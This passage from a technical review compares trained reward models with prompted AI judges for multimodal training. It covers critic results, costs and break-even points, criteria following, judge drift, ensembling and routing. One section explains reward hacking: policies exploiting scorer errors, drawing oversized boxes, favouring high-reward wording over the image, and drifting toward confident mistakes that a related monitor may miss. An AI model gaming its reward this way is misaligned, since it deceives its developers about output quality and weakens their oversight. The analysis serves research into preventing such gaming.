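Wu, Xing and colleagues describe this as a model learning from its own feedback, which is only loosely true. The generator, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512, uses a Qwen2.5-VL model to read prompts, but the critic is a separate Qwen-VL model whose weights never change. They also tried GPT-5.6 Luna as the critic. GenEval and GenEval2 test whether images show the right objects in the right colours and positions.

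| Critic | GenEval, 0–1 | GenEval2, 0–100 | Text in images, 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.747 | 32.58 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.808 | 32.37 | 0.761 |
| Qwen-VL, with a check on each rewritten prompt | 0.818 | 35.07 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no check | 0.882 | 35.53 | 0.775 |

Without the check, training with the stronger critic produced the better generator on all three benchmarks. This is some of the most direct evidence that a better judge leads to a better policy, though the Luna result on GenEval has no starting score from the same run. The largest difference on GenEval was in object placement, where the generator trained with Qwen-VL scored 8.79 out of 10 and the one trained with Luna scored 9.88.

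For the check, the generator makes a new image from the rewritten prompt, and training uses the prompt only if the critic accepts that image. The check brought the weaker critic almost level with Luna on GenEval2 and ahead of it on text, though the paper doesn't report Luna with the check in this comparison. Because the critic is checking its own work, an error it can't detect will pass both times, but the check still removes rewritten prompts that don't help.

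Critiques can also improve images without any training. When the starting model redrew each image once after a critique, its scores rose to 0.826 on GenEval and 42.52 on GenEval2. The trained generator scored 0.818 and 35.07 without redrawing, but its users don't have to wait for a critique and a second image. Combining training with redrawing gave the highest scores, 0.848 on GenEval and 46.23 on GenEval2.

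The gains came mostly on prompts the generator had handled badly, and scores on easier prompts fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100. Some of this is expected from how the researchers grouped the prompts. They called a prompt easy if the starting model's image had scored well, and some of those high scores were due to luck, so a fresh attempt would tend to score lower even without training.

The GenEval2 score of a newer generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, rose from 13.3 to 40.4, averaged over three runs. The paper calls this the stronger model, yet it started far below the older one's 32.6. A difference in set-up may explain the low start. If so, some of the 27-point gain could be recovery from settings that didn't suit the newer model.

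### Why pushing harder on a reward can make outputs worse

Every scorer overrates some outputs, so picking the highest score selects for overrating as well as for quality. Suppose each score is the output's real quality plus an unrelated error, and both quality and error follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of eight outputs will score about 2.0 above average, but its real quality will be only about 1.0 above average. With 64 outputs, the figures are about 3.3 and 1.7. In this mild case, choosing from more outputs still improves quality, but the scores overstate the improvement.

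Rare, large errors are more dangerous. If one output in 1,000 gets a score that is far too high, best-of-8 will return such an output for about 0.8% of requests, and that rate stays fixed because the policy doesn't change. A GRPO batch of 256 prompts with eight outputs each will contain about two of them. Each will score highest in its group, so training will make that kind of output more likely and the next batch will contain more, which is how a policy could end up writing only exclamation marks.

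GRPO's scaling limits how much any one output can influence an update. In a group of eight, an output that beats seven equally scored ones gets an advantage of about 2.65, however inflated its score is. The model still shifts toward that kind of output, but more slowly, because the same kind scores highest again in later batches.

The usual protection against exploiting the reward is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *UniEvo-VL* doesn't need one, because it doesn't maximise a score. In Yang, Ma and colleagues' fourth scalar run, a strong penalty combined with smaller steps mostly stopped the exploitation, but the policy's answers to open-ended prompts didn't improve. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work showing that such a penalty alone can fail when large errors are common enough. It also notes that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove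 it, because the models share systematic errors. Eisenstein and colleagues had found this for text.

Images give a policy additional ways to exploit a reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes policies that learn to produce wording that earns high rewards and to rely less on the image. A reward model that judges mostly from the text would encourage this. A policy can also learn to exploit a fixed rule, for example by drawing oversized boxes when the rule rewards overlap with an object. One remedy in the survey is to give the reward model a full reference solution, so that it can judge by more than plausible wording.

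*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models from 2B to 32B parameters with deliberately imperfect rewards on tasks that include safety questions about images. It varies the reward, the training algorithm and how ambiguous the data are to find out which of them make reward hacking worse.

### Whether policies exploit prompted judges or trained models sooner

To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to train the same policy twice, once on an untrained judge's scores and once on a trained reward model's, and have people check the outputs during training. Neither Zhang, Yang and colleagues nor Yang, Ma and colleagues trained a policy on an untrained judge's scores, so their results can't show which works better. The available evidence covers each kind of scorer separately.

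Trained scalar models have failed in practice, as in the case of the exclamation marks. A scoring head learns from ordinary answers, so its training doesn't determine how it will score a string of punctuation. Its score also has no upper limit, whereas an untrained judge that marks from 1 to 5 can't go above 5. A general-purpose model would presumably also recognise that repeated exclamation marks don't answer the question.

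Untrained judges have weaknesses that a policy could find early, because answers that benefit from them already appear in the policy's normal output. Several of these judges are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible explanation, and GPT-5 strongly favours reasoning that includes pictures.

If this reasoning is right, a policy trained on a scalar reward model might collapse suddenly and obviously, while one trained on an untrained judge would be more likely to drift towards confident, well-presented mistakes as its reward kept rising. Another prompted model used to check the policy's progress might favour the same answers as the judge and so fail to detect the drift.

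## Cost, upkeep and ways to combine the two

Training a reward model costs money up front, but each judgement after that costs very little. A prompted commercial judge needs almost no preparation, but its provider charges for every call. Which is cheaper depends on how many judgements the developer needs and how expensive a prompted model has to be to match the reward model's accuracy.

### What training costs

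Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained BaseReward on 2.8 million preference pairs, using 64 Nvidia H100 processors, and tried four learning rates. They don't report how long a run took. If they did one full run for each learning rate, each run took a day, and an H100 cost $3 an hour to rent, the computing would cost about $18,400.

The pairs came from existing datasets, so a developer who reuses them pays nothing for labels. New labels can cost far more than computing. For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues paid professional annotators $85 an hour, and three of them judged each pair of outputs. Each annotator rated both outputs on several scales, wrote reasons and then gave an overall preference.

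Hu and colleagues give no time per pair. As a rough guide, *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports 289 hours of human work on 707 pairs. If three annotators worked on every pair, each spent about eight minutes on it. Even at five minutes each, three annotators at $85 an hour would cost $21.25 per pair. Hu and colleagues discarded about half their pairs after labelling, which would double the cost to $42.50 per usable pair. At that rate, 5,000 usable pairs would cost $212,500, and a set as large as BaseReward's would cost $119 million.

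### The break-even point

Training pays for itself after this many comparisons:

fixed cost of training / (price of a prompted comparison − cost of the same comparison with the reward model)

The calculation below rests on these assumptions:

- A prompted comparison uses 2,000 input tokens, half of them for the image, and 500 output tokens, including any reasoning.
- One H100, at $3 an hour, scores five outputs a second with the reward model, so scoring a pair costs about 0.03 cents.
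- Training on public pairs costs $68,400, made up of $18,400 for computing and $50,000 for staff time.
- Adding 5,000 expert-labelled pairs raises that to $280,900.
- The prompted judge and the reward model are equally accurate.

The GPT prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the Claude price from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the Gemini prices from Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a software vendor's guide.

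| Prompted judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | One comparison | Break-even, public pairs | Break-even, with expert pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 3.6 cents | 1.9 million | 7.9 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | 1.8 cents | 3.9 million | 15.9 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.9 cents | 7.9 million | 32.4 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | 0.34 cents | 22.5 million | 92.4 million |

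Labelling a dataset once for DPO rarely reaches these numbers. Judging all 480,000 possible comparisons in the Silkie project with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $17,300, a quarter of the cheaper training budget.

Reinforcement learning reaches the break-even point much sooner. In the earlier GRPO example, judging every pair in both orders takes 14,336 comparisons per batch, so training a reward model pays for itself after about 134 batches. If the judge instead scores each output separately at the same price per call, breaking even takes about 940 batches. For best-of-8 with a knockout, it takes about 274,000 user requests.

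The length of the judge's reasoning affects cost as much as the choice of model does. With 3,000 output tokens instead of 500, a GPT-6.2 Astra comparison costs 13.6 cents and the break-even point falls to about 500,000. Discounts lower the cost and raise the break-even point. OpenAI charges 40% less for background requests that can take up to eight hours, which suits DPO labelling but would stall reinforcement learning. It also charges a twentieth of the normal price for GPT-6.2 Astra input it has already stored, such as a photograph that recurs in 56 comparisons. Anthropic lets customers combine its discounts for stored input and for batches.

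Prices also change. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1 did. Google lists one of its models at $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of 2026, and at twice those prices after that. If the doubling applies to Gemini 3.8 Flash, its break-even point on public pairs falls from 22.5 million comparisons to 10.7 million.

Training may never save money compared with using the cheapest judges. At OpenAI's discounted Flex rate, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens, so a comparison would cost about 0.02 cents, which is less than the cost of two scores from the reward model. Training may also save little or nothing for a developer who prompts an untrained 7B model on rented processors and asks only for a digit. In these cases, the reason to train would have to be better accuracy. The financial case for training is strongest when a small trained model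 can replace an expensive one, as with WorldReward's 9B model, which matched GPT-5.5 at judging camera movements.

The developer also pays much of the fixed cost again each time they retrain the reward model, for example because the policy has started making new kinds of mistakes.

### Changing the criteria

A developer can give a prompted judge a new criterion by adding a sentence to its instructions. A reward model usually needs new preference pairs. If the model produces several scores, as EditReward does, the developer can change how much each score counts without collecting new pairs, but this works only for qualities the model has already learned to score.

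The added sentence helps only if the judge follows it, and *Multi-Crit* tests whether judges do. The benchmark has 425 prompts, each with two answers, and 1,425 human labels, each marking which answer is better on one criterion. The criteria for open-ended requests are completeness, visual grounding, factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. Reasoning problems have a similar list that includes efficiency and willingness to explore alternatives. The judge sees one criterion at a time, with instructions to ignore everything else.

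Xiong, Ge and colleagues mostly kept pairs on which the criteria conflict. In one pair, two models narrate a comic panel for a blind listener. One answer describes more of what is visible but includes made-up colours for the characters' shirts, so it is better on visual grounding and worse on accuracy.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best, but it was right on every criterion for only 32.8% of open-ended prompts and 53.2% of reasoning prompts. These figures make it look less accurate than it is, because a single error makes the whole prompt count as wrong. An open-ended prompt has 3.3 labelled criteria on average, and o4-mini was right on 69.7% of individual criteria, so it would get all of a prompt's criteria right about 30% of the time if its errors were independent.

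A more revealing measure is how often the judge gets both criteria right when two criteria favour opposite answers. Random guessing would score 25%, and a judge that picks one answer overall and repeats that choice for every criterion would score zero.

| Judge | All criteria right, open-ended | All criteria right, reasoning | Conflicts right, open-ended | Conflicts right, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
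| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 43.1% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 29.8% | 45.2% | 38.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 41.3% | 44.9% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.4% | 37.3% | 33.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.4% | 16.7% | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| R1-Reward (trained 7B) | 17.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 24.6% |
| UnifiedReward (trained 7B) | 18.1% | 11.9% | 8.4% | 13.2% |

The commercial models sometimes adjusted their verdicts to the criterion. The untrained 7B model scored at or below chance when criteria conflicted, and preference training did little to change that. UnifiedReward, which like R1-Reward starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave different verdicts for conflicting criteria only 16.5% of the time on open-ended prompts, so it mostly applied the same standard regardless of its instructions.

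Training did help with one criterion, visual grounding, where R1-Reward's accuracy was 9 points higher than its backbone's on open-ended prompts and 11 points higher on reasoning prompts. Xiong, Ge and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to training data that gives each pair a single preference label, and they recommend training on separate criteria instead.

The researchers also removed pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, so judges would probably do better on ordinary pairs. Even so, a developer who rewrites a judge's instructions can't assume that its verdicts will change accordingly. Checking the new instructions on 300 expert-labelled pairs would cost about $12,750 at the rate above, far less than labelling 5,000 pairs for retraining.

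### Inspecting the judge and keeping it fixed

If a judge writes reasons, the developer can read them when a verdict looks wrong, although they may not be what produced the verdict. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, but its developer has the weights and training data, and so can reproduce an old judgement exactly, look for the training pairs that caused a recurring error, or examine the hidden states. An untrained open model gives the developer both written reasons and access to the weights, while a closed commercial model gives only its replies and whatever probability data the provider releases.

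Open weights also stay the same until the developer changes them, whereas a provider can withdraw a commercial judge. OpenAI's price list marks the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 as deprecated, which means OpenAI plans to withdraw it. The list also includes a model called "chat-latest", whose name suggests that OpenAI replaces the underlying model from time to time. Neither fact shows that providers change a named version without notice, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if one did.

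If the judge changed during reinforcement learning, the reward would change partway through. To detect this, the developer can keep a few hundred pairs and have the judge assess them again at intervals. Comparing the verdicts pair by pair is more sensitive than comparing accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same when new mistakes replace old ones. Some verdicts will differ by chance, so the developer first needs to know how often they differ when the judge hasn't changed.

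Developers can't avoid the difficulty by fine-tuning a commercial model, at least at OpenAI, which has closed fine-tuning to new users. Existing users can run their fine-tuned models only until OpenAI retires the base models.

### When the judge and the policy are related

A judge built from the same backbone as the policy may miss the policy's mistakes, as Sun and colleagues found with their early reward model. The risk applies to prompted judges as well as trained ones. In BaseReward's reinforcement learning test, the policy was Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the reward model was built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The policy still improved on the hallucination benchmark, but there was no second run with a reward model from another family, so it is unknown whether sharing a family slowed progress.

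A direct test would be to collect the policy's known errors, such as objects it invented, and compare the detection rates of judges from the policy's own model family and judges from other families. Using a judge from a different family probably helps, but it can't remove errors that most models share, such as the counting mistakes on HumanSightBench.

### Averaging two reward models

A developer can also use two backbones at once. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained reward models on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B and averaged their scores.

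| Reward model | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark | Multimodal RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.9% | 90.6% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.9% | 87.8% | 66.7% | 78.1% |
| Both, averaged | 83.4% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 82.6% |

Qwen and InternVL3 were equally good on VL-RewardBench, and averaging them added 3.5 points, so they must have made partly different mistakes. On Multimodal RewardBench, where InternVL3 was almost six points weaker, the average did slightly worse than Qwen alone. Averaging is therefore most useful when the models are about equally accurate.

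The final BaseReward ensemble combines models built on two generations of Qwen. It gained 2.3 points on VL-RewardBench and 0.8 on Multimodal RewardBench, so combining even closely related models can correct some of their individual errors. The gains may come more from smoothing out chance differences in training than from correcting a weakness the models share.

Scoring with two 7B models doubles the running cost, but the total is still less than a tenth of a cent per pair. The developer should check that both models spread their scores over a similar range. If one typically separates two answers by 5 points and the other by 0.5, the first will determine nearly every result.

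### Sending unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge

A reward model can handle most pairs of answers and pass those it is uncertain about to an expensive prompted judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with text in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, reads two answers together and estimates how much better one is. Uncertainty would be hard to define for a scalar model, which scores each answer separately, because adding a constant to all its scores leaves its preferences unchanged.

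The model also calculates how unfamiliar the pair is:

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair, Σ is a matrix calculated from the training pairs, and λ is a scaling factor. The value of u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and rises for pairs unlike them. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, an untrained reasoning model.

The method sends the judge unfamiliar pairs rather than close ones, because an unfamiliar pair may have a clear winner that the reward model hasn't learned to recognise. When two answers are nearly equal, people may disagree about which is better, however good the judge is.

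The table compares this rule with sending the same number of pairs at random, on two text benchmarks. The percentages in the first column are approximate.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, unfamiliar pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, unfamiliar pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
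| 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

A quarter of the calls brought two-thirds of the possible improvement on RewardBench, but only 43% on RM-Bench. The reward model was much weaker on RM-Bench, scoring 59.5% on mathematics against DeepSeek-R1's 95.7%, and it evidently made many mistakes on pairs that looked familiar.

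The effect on a trained policy was smaller. Training with the reward model alone raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, from 24.5% to 28.1%. Sending 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when Xu and colleagues randomly picked a similar number to send. They didn't train a policy on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain this represents.

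Routing also saves time. Judging RewardBench's 2,985 pairs took 107 seconds with the reward model alone, 540 seconds when a quarter of the pairs were sent on to DeepSeek-R1, and 1,113 seconds when all of them were. The DeepSeek-R1 service handled 200 requests a minute. At that rate, a GRPO batch that compares every pair once would need 36 minutes for its 7,168 comparisons, or nine minutes if only a quarter were sent.

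The cost saving is less decisive, because sending a quarter of comparisons to GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about 0.9 cents per comparison on average, the same as sending all of them to GPT-6.2 Sol. A developer should test using Sol for everything first, since it is simpler.

Images add a difficulty that the text experiments couldn't reveal. The estimate of unfamiliarity depends on what the model extracts from the input. If the image encoder misses the empty motorcycle seat, the pair may look ordinary, and the reward model will keep it.

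### Separate rewards for separate tasks

Many multimodal models also answer questions that contain no image, and one reward model may not be best for questions both with and without images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B once on their seven chosen datasets and once on just the four text-only ones. The extra multimodal data didn't improve its judgement of text. Text-only language models of similar size, trained on the same four datasets, did better than either version.

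One paper recommends training a separate reward model for text and choosing between it and the multimodal model according to the input. Adding a text-only model to the paper's averaged pair of models raised the score on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7% and left the multimodal score unchanged. Where a question has a known answer, a simple rule can replace or supplement both models.

Developers' own systems follow a similar pattern. Zhang, Yang and colleagues summarise four technical reports from 2025:

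- ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL uses a generative reward model that compares the policy's output with a reference answer.
- Kuaishou's Keye-VL also uses a generative reward model.
- Xiaomi's MiMo-VL has one reward model for text-only questions and another for multimodal tasks.
- GLM-4.1V-Thinking uses different reward methods for different kinds of data.

Keye-VL's "generative reward model" could be a trained judge or one that was only prompted, since the label fits both. Seed1.5-VL's reference answers can help either kind of judge, for the same reason that the checklists described earlier can.
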